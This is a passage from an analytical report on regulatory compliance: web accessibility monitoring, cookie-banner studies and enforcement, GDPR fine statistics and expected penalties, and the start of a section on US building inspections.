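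| Complete accessibility statements, simplified test, 2022–24 | 8% | 65% |

The rise from 1% to 70% overstates the improvement, because the second figure includes sites that had only a short-term plan as well as sites that made the repairs. Individual faults are a cleaner measure. Officials found 26,171 faults in the simplified tests. Owners fixed 13,882 (53%) and left 3,693 unfixed. Officials never retested the other 8,596, because the page had gone or the organisation hadn't replied. Owners had fixed 79% of the faults that were retested.

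No comparison group of untested public bodies exists, so some of these repairs might have happened without the testing. Most of them probably wouldn't have, because the wider web changed little over the same period.

Twelve weeks after the first letter, about a third of the sites were acceptable, and further correspondence raised that to 70%. The final figure in the earlier round was 59%, and the Government Digital Service partly credits the extra correspondence for the increase. Officials also tried harder to find the right person to write to, and the share of organisations that never answered fell from 20% to 6%. Some replied only when officials said they were passing the file to the enforcement body. Of the 93 public bodies in England and Wales that then got a letter from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, 66 complied without formal enforcement, and the other cases were still open.

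The results don't seem to last very well. Between 2022 and 2024 officials retested 97 sites from the first round and compared both sets of results for 47 of them. Issues per page had fallen from 3.3 to 2.0, but the number of sites that ended the round in an acceptable state was 23 both times, because six sites had reached that state and six had lost it. The Government Digital Service says that the sample is small and its methods had changed, and reports that knowledge of accessibility can disappear when staff leave.

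Relying on complaints would have uncovered almost none of these failures. Over nearly three years the complaints service passed on 12 cases, while officials tested 1,224 websites and apps on their own initiative. The accessibility statements also show that organisations can respond to a rule requiring a document by publishing an incomplete one. In the second round, 85% of sites and apps had a statement at the first test, but very few statements were complete, and some organisations had pasted in the government's template without replacing the sample text.

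Luxembourg also audits every year, and its results have improved. Luxembourg's Information and Press Service, in *2025* (2026), reports that the average public site met 44% of the accessibility criteria in 2021, 61% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only 16 sites had the full audit in 2025, and one of them, the country's new Digital Accessibility Observatory, publishes accessibility audits and scored 100%. Without it, the average would be about 64%. In lighter audits of 93 sites, central government averaged 74% and local government 57%, which suggests that steady monitoring doesn't make up for differences in staff and money.

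### Is the standard too hard?

Most of the WCAG failures that testers find seem feasible to fix, although governments and companies often say the standard is too demanding. Ten WCAG criteria, covering problems such as pale text, poor keyboard access and unclear links, accounted for 80% of the issues in Britain's simplified tests. Councils, colleges and hospitals fixed most of the faults that officials retested, usually within months. Norway's inspection director told Inside Telecom that most of the errors in the municipal and school systems were neither especially expensive nor technically difficult to correct.

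The complaint has more force against full compliance, which the law usually requires. None of the 52 British sites tested in detail complied at first, and they averaged 53 issues each. In Luxembourg, few sites reach full compliance even after years of audits. Some criteria are also expensive to meet. Norway delayed its requirement for audio description (a spoken account of what a video shows) by a year while it studied the cost to municipalities. Apps that don't work with a keyboard or in both screen orientations may need a partial rewrite, and British testers found that these were the app faults owners tended to leave unfixed.

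The Government Digital Service asked monitored organisations what obstacles they faced, and 276 replied. Funding and awareness of the regulations were the most common answers, at 53% each, followed by training at 45%. A third cited a lack of support from their own leaders. More time or a weaker standard would do little to help an organisation that doesn't know about the rule.

Like the American and EU laws, the British regulations let an organisation claim that a repair would be too heavy a burden, if it first compares the cost with the benefit to users. By the end of monitoring, organisations had made this claim for 17% of sites in the simplified tests and 57% of apps. Some of them had never done the comparison.

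## Cookie banners: guidance, fines, software suppliers and sweeps

British public bodies had little to gain from an inaccessible website, and most fixed the reported faults, or promised to, once an official wrote to them. Owners of commercial websites often gain from an unlawful cookie banner, because advertisers pay more for visitors they can track and the banner's design strongly affects how many visitors agree to tracking. Nouwens and colleagues review four experiments in which removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the acceptance rate by 13 to 30 percentage points, in one case from 55% to 77%. A lawful banner can therefore cost the owner money for as long as it stays up, while most accessibility repairs are a one-off expense.

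### What visitors see

Nouwens and colleagues collected their data in August and early September 2024. They listed up to 10,000 popular websites for each of 31 countries, choosing sites by national address endings such as .fr, and successfully loaded 254,148 of them. Their software waited for each page to finish loading, moved the mouse in case the banner needed prompting, and searched for typical banner phrases in all the countries' official languages. It found a banner on 67% of the sites. Only 15% of those banners were minimally compliant, which meant meeting three conditions:

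- The first screen has both an "accept" and a "reject" option, and neither is much more prominent than the other. The software scored prominence from features such as colour and contrast.
- No optional use of data is switched on in advance.
- The visitor can agree to some uses and not others, through tick boxes on the first screen or a settings button.

These conditions leave out much of what the law requires. The software didn't check whether the text was informative, whether visitors could change their minds later, or whether sites set cookies before visitors clicked. The true compliance rate is therefore probably below 15%.

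Most failures involved the reject option. An accept option appeared on 88% of banners and a reject option on 45%. Another 24% of banners made rejecting less prominent than accepting, and 9% offered no options and only announced that the site used cookies.

The national rates ranged from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia, but a country's rank depends heavily on the definition. Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option, 72%, but only 17% met all three conditions, probably because Danish banners usually made "accept" stand out more than "reject".

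Reject options have become more common since 2020, when most studies found them on fewer than 10% of banners. Pre-ticked boxes have become rarer. Early studies found them on about half of the banners with tick boxes, and Nouwens and colleagues found them on 17%. The rule against them is unusually clear, and the EU's highest court confirmed it in 2019.

### What happens after a visitor refuses

Checking whether a cookie banner's buttons work requires clicking them. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) describes a crawler that did this on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU and the UK, drawn from a March 2023 list. On each site, the crawler tried the available choices one at a time, browsed some further pages after each, and recorded the cookies. A machine-learning model then sorted the cookies by purpose. A site counted as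 tracking only if it set at least two analytics or advertising cookies, so a single misclassified cookie wasn't enough.

Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% apparently kept tracking visitors who pressed it. Of the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set tracking cookies before the visitor did anything. A hand check of 500 sites found that 91% of the crawler's reports of ignored refusals were correct, but that the crawler missed more than a third of the real cases, so 65.4% is probably too low.

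About 5,600 sites, or 11% of those with a banner, both offered a reject button and appeared to honour it. Some of the others didn't need one because they didn't track anyone.

More popular websites were more likely to offer a reject button but also more likely to ignore refusals. Among the top 1,000 sites in each country, 55% of banners with an accept button lacked a reject button, compared with 64% among sites ranked around 500,000th. But the popular sites ignored 70% of refusals, and the less popular ones 57%. Bouhoula and colleagues call this a façade of compliance and blame a mixture of ignorance and malice. Such paper compliance needn't be deliberate, because a large site tends to load code from more outside companies, any of which could set a cookie despite a refusal.

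*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) describes a stricter test. In October 2024 its tool, ConsentChk, visited English-language sites from the global top 20,000. It opened each site's cookie settings, rejected everything a visitor can reject, and compared the cookies the site still used with those the banner's software had declared. From an Irish connection, 96.18% of the sites did not fully respect the visitor's choices.

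That figure is not comparable with the 65.4%. ConsentChk covered only sites that bought their banners from OneTrust, its sister brand CookiePro or Cookiebot. It also counted a site as an offender for a single cookie, whereas Bouhoula and colleagues required two, and it included cookies the site had failed to declare as well as those the visitor had rejected. An undeclared cookie doesn't always break the law. A site with one stray cookie also counts the same as a site that ignores refusals altogether.

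The tool also loaded the same sites from other countries. Each site set on average almost 12 more cookies when loaded from the United States than from Ireland. European law evidently changes what websites do, even though nearly all of them still don't fully comply with it.

### Suppliers or regulators

Researchers disagree about why some banners comply and others don't. Nouwens and colleagues point to the consent management platforms (CMPs), the companies whose software supplies at least 67% of all banners. Three of them, Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust, account for 38% of the CMP banners. Compliance varies far more between suppliers than between countries:

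| Supplier | Banners found | Minimally compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| tarteaucitron | 1,153 | 54% |

If Usercentrics and CookieYes had matched Shopify's rate, the share of compliant banners across all 31 countries would have risen from 15% to about 25%.

In a regression, a site's choice of consent management platform (CMP) explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance. Whether the national regulator had published guidance on banners explained 0.8%, and the site's popularity explained 0.1%. With the other factors held constant, compliance was 2.8 percentage points higher where the regulator had published guidance. A national history of fines made no detectable difference.

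Nouwens and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that fines don't work. Regulators don't publish all their fines, and a yes-or-no variable for fines doesn't capture their size, timing or publicity. Regulators may also fine most often where compliance is worst, which would hide any good the fines did.

The contrast between 17.8% and 0.8% is also less striking than it looks, because a national policy can't explain why two sites in the same country differ, and most of the variation lies within countries. National compliance rates had a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, so differences between countries made up only about 3% of the total variation in whether a banner complied (0.059² divided by 0.15 × 0.85). Even a perfect measure of everything regulators do could hardly have explained more than that.

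The 17.8% figure for CMPs is probably too high. The regression's statistics imply a sample of 270,369, the number of addresses the researchers tried to visit, including those without a banner. A site that uses a CMP nearly always has a banner, so part of the 17.8% may only reflect whether a site has one. Among banners alone, the published rates for twenty large suppliers explain about 9% of the variation, and the remaining suppliers would add to that. The supplier is still the best predictor in the data, but by a smaller margin.

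*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The study used two web archives to replay old copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. The software found a banner throughout that period on 2,479 of the sites. The share of those sites that offered both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% (73 sites) to 30.66% (760 sites). Growth was fastest during 2022 and from December 2023.

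In a manual check, the method caught only about half of the banners a person could find, and the archived copies were collected through American internet connections. The 2,479 sites had also adopted banners early, so they may not be typical. These flaws seem unlikely to produce a tenfold rise, because they affected both the early and the late copies.

Dimova and colleagues then compared the countries' records. The table shows some of their figures beside the rates that Nouwens and colleagues measured at about the same time.

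| Country | Cookie cases | Cookie fines | Banners with "reject", Sept 2024 (Dimova and colleagues) | Minimally compliant banners, Aug–Sept 2024 (Nouwens and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | none recorded | 61% | 17% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 43% | 28% |
| Slovakia | none recorded | none recorded | 43% | 25% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 42% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 14 | €1.2 million | 26% | 9% |
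| Poland | 2 | €0.04 million | 20% | 10% |
| Slovenia | none recorded | none recorded | 18% | 3% |

Across 23 countries, the average share of banners offering "reject" correlated with both the number of cases (0.42, only just statistically significant) and the publication of guidance (0.62, also significant). But there are large exceptions. Denmark has the highest share without a recorded fine, and Slovakia does as well as Spain without a recorded case. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere may have spilled over into Slovakia. The correlations also don't show that regulators improved the banners, because a public that cares about privacy might produce both an active regulator and better banners.

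The two studies roughly agree on guidance, after allowing for the difference in what they measure: one compares websites and the other compares countries. Regulators don't always give similar guidance, though. The Italian regulator has told websites that a visitor's first action on the banner should give consent and never refuse it, which is nearly the opposite of the French position.

They disagree more sharply about suppliers. Dimova and colleagues also found wide gaps between CMPs. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners offered "reject", compared with 13% for a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% for banners that sites built themselves. But they conclude that CMPs contributed little to the improvement, because banners with and without a CMP improved at similar times. No large supplier ever switched all its customers to a compliant design, though it could have. Some CMPs sell "consent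 optimisation", which helps a site find the design that gets the most people to accept.

Both studies could be right, because comparing countries at a single time can miss an effect that shows up when they are tracked over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of banners comply in each of two countries. The regulator in one country fines a famous company, website owners in both countries read the news, and compliance rises to 20% in both. A researcher who compares the countries only afterwards finds the same rate in each, and so sees no effect. A researcher with archived pages sees a 15-point rise just after the fine, but this method could also credit the fine with a rise caused by something else in the same months.

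For suppliers the bias runs the other way. If half of one supplier's banners comply and a tenth of another's do, and those rates stay constant, a snapshot shows a large gap between the suppliers. A history shows no change in either rate, so there is no change that the choice of supplier could explain.

The history may also understate the role of suppliers. In 2018, 53% of the sites with a CMP used Cookies Consent, the tool with the 13% rate. By 2024 only 6% did, while OneTrust had grown from 1% of such sites to 20%, and Cookiebot from 10% to 24%. The site owner decides to move from a weak supplier to a better one, but the new supplier's default settings probably account for much of the improvement.

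### France and Google

In the best-known enforcement case, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million on 31 December 2021 because their banners let visitors accept cookies in one click but made them go through a settings screen to refuse. The fines also changed banners in countries where the CNIL has no powers. In April 2022 Google announced a new banner with a reject button, which it introduced across the EU. Facebook's owner, Meta, later made similar changes outside France.

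Other French websites seem to have responded too. By March 2022, according to Dimova and colleagues, 16% more French sites offered a reject option, and by September a further 22% did. They saw no similar rise after the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. French sites changed much more after a large fine applied the guidance to a famous company than they did after the guidance alone.

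The account is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 81 French sites in the sample had a banner throughout, and 34 of them offered "reject" at the end, so the jump amounts to a few dozen websites at most. Complaints from a campaign group were also arriving in the same period and may have contributed. Toubiana works for the CNIL, which is no reason to doubt the data but is relevant because the paper credits the CNIL's case.

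### The noyb complaints

The campaign group was noyb, a European privacy organisation chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems. In March 2021 it scanned websites that used OneTrust and found unlawful banners on 3,672 of them. It drafted complaints against the most visited of these sites, sent each owner the draft, and allowed up to 60 days to fix the banner before filing with a regulator. By its own count, it filed more than 700 complaints.

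In October 2022 noyb repeated the scan and published the results in *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022). Of the 1,631 sites it could compare across both scans, 483 had received a draft complaint. Owners had fixed nearly half of the violations in that group, and more than half of its sites now had a reject button. The other 1,148 sites had heard nothing from noyb, but 543 of them (47%) had also improved their banners.

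One result counts violations and the other counts sites, so the two aren't directly comparable. According to noyb, 56% of all 1,631 sites improved, which implies that about 77% of the warned sites made some improvement, compared with 47% of the unwarned ones. The 30-point gap suggests that a direct warning helped, although noyb didn't choose the sites at random. It warned the most popular ones, which have more staff and more to lose. Most of the unwarned sites that improved still fell short of full compliance by noyb's standard. Only 78, or about 7% of all unwarned sites, achieved it.

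According to noyb, the changes on sites it never contacted are a deterrent effect. Some of them probably are, and noyb reports hearing from companies that acted after the announcement. But every site in the comparison used the same supplier, and noyb also says that banner suppliers changed their default settings in response to the complaints. Some banners may therefore have improved through a software update, even if the site's owner had never heard of noyb. The CNIL also issued its fines between the two scans, which may explain some of the changes.

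These sites added reject buttons unusually quickly. Of the 1,377 that had no reject button in 2021, 574 (42%) had added one 18 months later. In the wider sample of Dimova and colleagues, about 7.5% of the banners without a reject button gained one during 2022, which was one of the two fastest periods.

The weakest point is that the second scan could match only 1,631 of the original 3,672 sites. The others had closed, changed supplier or moved to a version of OneTrust that noyb's software couldn't read. The true improvement was larger if the owners who updated their software were also the ones who fixed their banners, and smaller if sites switched to a supplier that asked less of them.

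Regulators contributed very little directly. In October 2022 noyb was still waiting for the first decisions on complaints it had filed in August 2021. The owners who changed their banners did so because they might be penalized, though no regulator had yet imposed a penalty in these cases.

### The ICO's sweep of 1,000 websites

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tested all of the 1,000 most used websites in the UK. It checked whether each site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site stored them even when the visitor hadn't consented. Unlike the snapshot of 31 countries, this test covered the sites' conduct as well as their design.

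The ICO (2025) reports that 415 sites passed without any intervention. It sent letters to the other 585 explaining what was wrong and opened investigations where the letters didn't work. In 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, the formal step before an order. By December 2025, 564 of the 585 (96%) had passed a later test, and at least 547 owners had changed their sites without receiving a preliminary notice.

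The ICO had no comparison group, but the 564 failing sites probably wouldn't all have been fixed in the same period without the sweep. The broader trend was slow, and these owners had a letter describing their sites' faults. Some of the 415 may have acted early because they expected a test, in which case the sweep also influenced sites outside the 564.

The regulator also met banner suppliers (CMPs) that serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. It says they made significant changes so that their banners comply by default. These defaults also reach customers far outside the top 1,000, so this may turn out to be the more lasting part of the work. But because suppliers changed their banners too, nobody can say how many of the 564 changes came from owners acting on a letter and how many from a supplier's update.

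The test covered only advertising cookies and only the three checks, so a site could pass with uninformative text or undeclared analytics cookies. The 979 passes are from each site's most recent test, and a site can change its banner the next day. The ICO promises periodic retests to stop owners returning to their old practices. The 1,000 most used sites belong largely to organisations with lawyers and reputations to protect, which are the most likely to answer a regulator's letter.

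Later figures from smaller or foreign sites are much worse. Researchers at Swansea University audited all 624 gambling websites licensed in Britain and found at least one cookie-banner breach on 86% of them, according to The News International's *86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law* (2026). About a quarter had no reject option, a figure also reported in *Just 14% of UK Gambling Sites Are GDPR Compliant on Cookies* (Tupikova, 2026). The Swansea test differs from the ICO's because it counted manipulative design as well as missing buttons, but a missing reject option would fail both, and a quarter is a lot for an industry whose companies all hold a British licence. The sweep's gains don't seem to have spread far on their own.

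In October 2026 the agency Nixon published a test of 200 well-known European food and personal care brands. *Majority of European food and personal care brand websites send visitor data* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 80% of the sites sent data to Google before the visitor had made a choice. Most of these sites were presumably never part of the British sweep, and sending data isn't quite the same as storing a cookie, so the test can't show that the ICO's results have worn off. But it suggests that ordinary European sites that haven't received a regulator's letter still behave much as Bouhoula and colleagues found in 2023.

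Parliament has since changed the British rules. The 2025 Act exempts some analytics cookies from consent, though not advertising cookies, and raises the maximum fine for breaking the cookie rules 35-fold (Rijo 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The exemptions will improve measured compliance a little even if no site changes its behaviour, because the rule will no longer cover some sites that used to break it.

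### Moving consent into the browser

A more radical remedy would move the choice about cookies from banners run by website owners and their suppliers to the browser. A visitor would set a preference once, the browser would send it to every site, and the sites would have to obey it. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law.

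The idea would directly address the problem of banner design. Nouwens and colleagues counted 115 suppliers and tens of thousands of home-made banners, but only a few companies make the browsers that most people use. Testing would also be easier, because a regulator could switch on the refusal signal, visit any number of sites and record the cookies, without needing software to recognise a reject button in dozens of languages. Dimova and colleagues support the article partly because it would make oversight simpler.

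A browser signal would do less about sites that ignore a refusal. A website that keeps tracking people who press "reject" can also keep tracking people whose browser sends a refusal, unless the browser blocks the cookies itself or somebody checks. The Commission's original text also seemed to have a gap. Heer (2026), in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, read it as letting publishers and media companies ignore the signal and ask for consent anyway.

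Google asked the EU to delete the article, calling it a "proven-failed architecture". Google was presumably referring to earlier signals such as Do Not Track, which most websites ignored. But Do Not Track was voluntary, so its failure is a weak argument against a compulsory signal. Google also has a stake in the outcome, since it makes the most widely used browser and earns most of its money from advertising. The tracking cookies that ConsentChk most often found after a refusal belonged to Google and Meta.

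The Council, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and names Germany as an opponent of the article. In September, noyb's *Open Letter*, from a coalition of 19 civil society organisations, businesses and academics, asked for the article to be reinstated. The coalition wants a binding signal that applies separately to each company and purpose, so that a visitor could allow one site to measure its audience and still refuse advertising everywhere.

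The member states didn't restore it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on 21 October. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, that position would reduce the number of banners but put no duty on browsers. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission before any of this becomes law, and Parliament could put the article back. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's political groups were still far apart on the package in early October.

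## GDPR enforcement data: how likely a penalty is

The website owners who repaired their cookie banners after a letter from noyb were responding to the risk of a fine, since no regulator had yet imposed one. Eight years of enforcement records allow a rough estimate of that risk, for cookie banners and for the GDPR's other duties. The expected cost of a case ranges from under €100 to over €300,000, depending on which fines and cases the calculation includes.

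### Two totals

Two law firms publish the best-known totals for GDPR fines. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports €7.1 billion from May 2018 to 10 January 2026. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) reports €6.11 billion, although it covers seven more weeks.

A single fine probably explains most of the gap. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, and DLA Piper counts it. In March 2026 another ruling set it aside and returned the case to the regulator, and CMS appears to have removed it. CMS's total rose by only €488 million in roughly the same year that DLA Piper counted €1.2 billion of new fines, a shortfall about the size of the Amazon fine. About €250 million of the gap remains. Some regulators keep their fines confidential, and DLA Piper can't always separate French fines under the GDPR from those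 under the cookie rules.

Both totals depend heavily on one country. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed €4.04 billion in fines, or 57% of DLA Piper's total, including eight of the ten largest. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, makes up a sixth of all the money. When it dropped out of the annual comparison, the yearly total fell by a third, although DLA Piper (2025) saw no easing of enforcement. The next big fine will distort the figures again, and DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz Ausgabe 11/2026* (2026) reports one of €403 million against Google over location data.

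Companies had paid about €20 million, or half of one per cent, of the fines imposed by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Irish law bars the commission from collecting a fine while an appeal is pending, and most of the fines are under appeal. The commission says it regards none of them as uncollectable.

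### Many small fines or a few large ones

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national DPAs together, publishes their figures each year. The table uses the 2025 numbers from its *Clarity in action* (2026), and the averages are calculated from those numbers.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
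| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | €1,161 million | €537,000 |

Slovakia issued a quarter of the fines, but they made up only 0.04% of the total value. Ireland and France together accounted for 88% of the value with 4% of the fines. These amounts are fines imposed, and not all of them may have been collected. The EDPB's own text gives a lower total, €1,146 million. Entering the Czech figure in Poland's row would produce exactly this difference, so it is probably a copying error.

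The contrast between Ireland and Spain is weaker evidence of a difference in strictness than it seems. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its regulator leads the largest cases. Many of Spain's fines are against private individuals, often for unlawful video cameras. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on when to fine and when to use other powers, which may make national practices more similar.

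### The 1.3% figure

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that 1.3% of the cases before DPAs between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. A case here is either a complaint or an investigation that a regulator opened itself. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%. Ireland's was 0.26%, France's 0.10% and the Netherlands' 0.03%. The raw numbers come from the EDPB (2023), which had asked each authority for its own statistics.

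The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), which draws on the same answers, lists more than 6,680 fines, more than 20,000 investigations on regulators' own initiative, and over 100,000 complaints a year. Over five and a half years, the complaints and investigations add up to about 570,000 cases, of which about 1.2% ended in a fine.

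The figure is harder to interpret because a complaint is only an allegation. Some complaints describe nothing unlawful, and many can concern the same company. Regulators settled over 20,000 complaints amicably, three times the number of fines. Besides fining a company, they can reprimand it or order it to change its practice. In 2022 the 24 authorities that supplied figures took about 6,700 decisions using any of these formal powers, roughly six for every hundred complaints. Germany received 32,300 complaints and took 3,261 such decisions, while the Netherlands received 13,133 and took 17. At least in the Netherlands, then, noyb's charge of inactivity holds even when all these decisions are counted.

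The number of complaints, which is the denominator in these rates, also grows for reasons unrelated to regulators. Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, and DataAgenda attributes the rise partly to chatbots that draft complaints on request. In Spain, noyb counted 15,128 complaints and 378 fines in 2022. By 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *Enforcement Trends in European Data Protection*, a vendor's summary, complaints had risen to 30,931 and fines had fallen to 324. The regulator issued only a seventh fewer fines, but fines as a share of complaints fell from 2.5% to 1%.

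noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and by its own count its cases produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023. It knows the system well and has every reason to pick unflattering comparisons. One of them sets Spain's 378 fines against 3.7 million speeding tickets. A speed camera has already measured the offence by the time a ticket goes out, whereas a data protection complaint still needs an investigation. Another sets the Dutch regulator's 2023 budget of almost €37 million against the €1.98 million it imposed in fines that year. The same regulator has since imposed a single fine of €290 million.

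### What a violation should cost on paper

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company complies when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of complying, including any lost revenue. Multiplying noyb's 1.3% fine rate by CMS's average fine of €2.28 million gives an expected penalty of about €30,000 per case opened. That would pay for a consultant and some staff training, but it wouldn't persuade a large publisher to give up the revenue from tracking its readers.

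The €30,000 estimate is poor, mainly because it multiplies two figures that cover different sets of fines. The 1.3% includes fines that regulators never published, while CMS's average covers 2,685 published ones. CMS's database grew by 440 fines in about the same year in which regulators reported 2,161 to the EDPB, so it probably includes about one in five, and presumably the bigger ones. The Commission's figures match the 1.3% much better. They show 6,680 fines totaling €4.2 billion, or about €630,000 each. Multiplying that average by 1.3% gives an expected penalty of about €8,200.

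Even that average is unrepresentative, because Ireland and Luxembourg imposed about €3.5 billion of the €4.2 billion through a small number of decisions. Excluding the amounts they imposed, the average fine drops below €100,000 and the expected penalty to about €1,300. Expected penalties differ even more between countries. Multiplying each country's 2018–2023 rate of fines per case by its average fine in 2025 gives €59 per case in Slovakia, about €5,800 in France and about €345,000 in Ireland. Slovakia has by far the lowest expected penalty of the three, although a case there is the most likely to end in a fine. The Irish figure comes from a handful of decisions against global companies, so it does not apply to a small business such as a dental practice in Cork.

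All these sums start from a case, and most violators never become one. A fuller version of the model needs another factor:

expected penalty = chance that a violation leads to a case × chance that a case leads to a fine × size of the fine

Cookie banners suggest how small the first factor can be, meaning the chance that a violator becomes a case. The 2024 snapshot of 31 countries implies that about 145,000 banners failed even the minimum conditions. If every GDPR fine in 2025 had gone to a different one of those websites, 1.5% of them would have been fined. The real share was lower, because many of the fines concerned cameras, data breaches or staff records. If, hypothetically, one violator in a hundred became a case, the expected penalty would fall from €1,300 to €13.

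Other costs push the estimate back up. The Irish regulator fined Meta and also ordered it to suspend its data transfers, and such an order could cost a company more than the fine. Companies can also face compensation claims. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it, though Ireland's Supreme Court expects awards for distress alone to be "very, very modest". The 1.3% also understates the risk for a company with a serious and well-documented violation, because the denominator includes weak complaints.

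The largest technology companies have a high chance of facing a case. Regulators have repeatedly investigated them, and nine of the ten largest fines went to that sector. The amount they owe after appeal and the date they pay it therefore matter more.

### Cross-border cases

A company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the DPA of the country where it has its main European base. That lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.

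The EDPB reported that a binding decision on a dispute took the equivalent of 3.5 staff working for three months on average, and that 57% of authorities didn't consider themselves properly equipped for this cooperation. The workload is also growing, as new cross-border cases rose from 350 in 2024 to 414 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*.

The EDPB issued no binding decisions in either year, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, but fewer disputes could also mean weaker decisions. All nine binding decisions the Commission counted up to late 2023 required the lead authority to change its draft, and several led to significant fines. noyb says its two biggest cases against Meta had to go through this procedure before Ireland fined the company almost €1.6 billion.

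Ordinary complaints move faster than landmark cases. The average time to close a complaint ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania, and Ireland closed half of its complaints within three months. Ireland is among the countries that settle complaints most often, so its median can be short even though its landmark cases last for years.

Delay lowers the expected penalty. If a company can earn 7% a year on its money, a €100 million fine paid after five years costs it about €71 million in today's money, unless interest accrues. Meanwhile, the company may keep the revenue from the disputed practice, and it may win an appeal, as Amazon has, at least for now.

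The EU has responded with a procedural regulation, which the Commission proposed in July 2023. It harmonises how authorities handle cross-border complaints, when they must hear the complainant and the company, and how they cooperate. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The rules apply from April 2027 and should shorten investigations, but they set no deadline for the national courts, where most of Ireland's €4 billion in fines is held up.

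### Whether fines change what companies do

noyb also surveyed data protection professionals, who see these decisions from inside companies. It found that 67.4% thought a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% thought the same of a fine on another organisation. If the second answer is accurate, the per-case calculation misses most of a fine's effect. One decision against a well-known company reaches thousands of others that no regulator has contacted, and a manager who reads about a €1.2 billion fine is unlikely to multiply it by 1.3%.

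But the survey measures the opinions of people with an interest in the answer, since a credible threat of fines helps privacy officers argue for funding. Respondents judged what would influence a company, which is easier than judging what did. The Commission says that large fines have led companies to "take data protection seriously", but the phrase comes from a report based on interviews with the regulators themselves.

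There is much less evidence that penalties change conduct. Reject buttons became more common on French websites after the CNIL fined Google, and this is one of the few cases where researchers could observe other companies before and after a penalty. The finding comes from a few dozen websites. Studying the GDPR's less visible duties, such as restricting who can open a hospital's patient files, in the same way would require access to the organisation's systems.

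Regulators could get that access through their power to inspect. In 2025, 32 of them jointly examined how 764 organisations handle requests to erase personal data. The EDPB published the recurring problems and non-binding recommendations in February 2026. If the regulators fined some of the offenders, wrote to others and then examined all 764 organisations again, they would learn more about deterrence than they can from fine totals.

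## Building codes: permits, inspections and what they achieve

A data protection authority has to find an offender before it can act. American building departments rarely have to search for new buildings, because builders must come to them for a permit and a certificate of occupancy. This should make permits and inspections one of the most effective ways to close a compliance gap. Yet new American houses that have all gone through this process nearly always comply with some requirements and mostly fail others.

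### What gets past an inspector

Each stage catches different faults. During plan review, an official compares the drawings with the code and withholds the permit until they match. This is the cheapest time to correct a mistake, but drawings can't show whether the builder will follow them. Inspectors visit the site to check this, usually before the concrete is poured and again before wallboard covers the frame, pipes and wiring. A mistake made after the visit can stay in the wall for the life of the house. The certificate covers the whole building, even though most of the structure is out of sight by the final inspection.

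A study funded by the US Department of Energy shows which faults get past inspection (Blanding, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022, *Residential Energy Code Field Studies*). In seven states, teams visited houses under construction with their own test equipment, so they could compare what an inspector would see with what a test measured.

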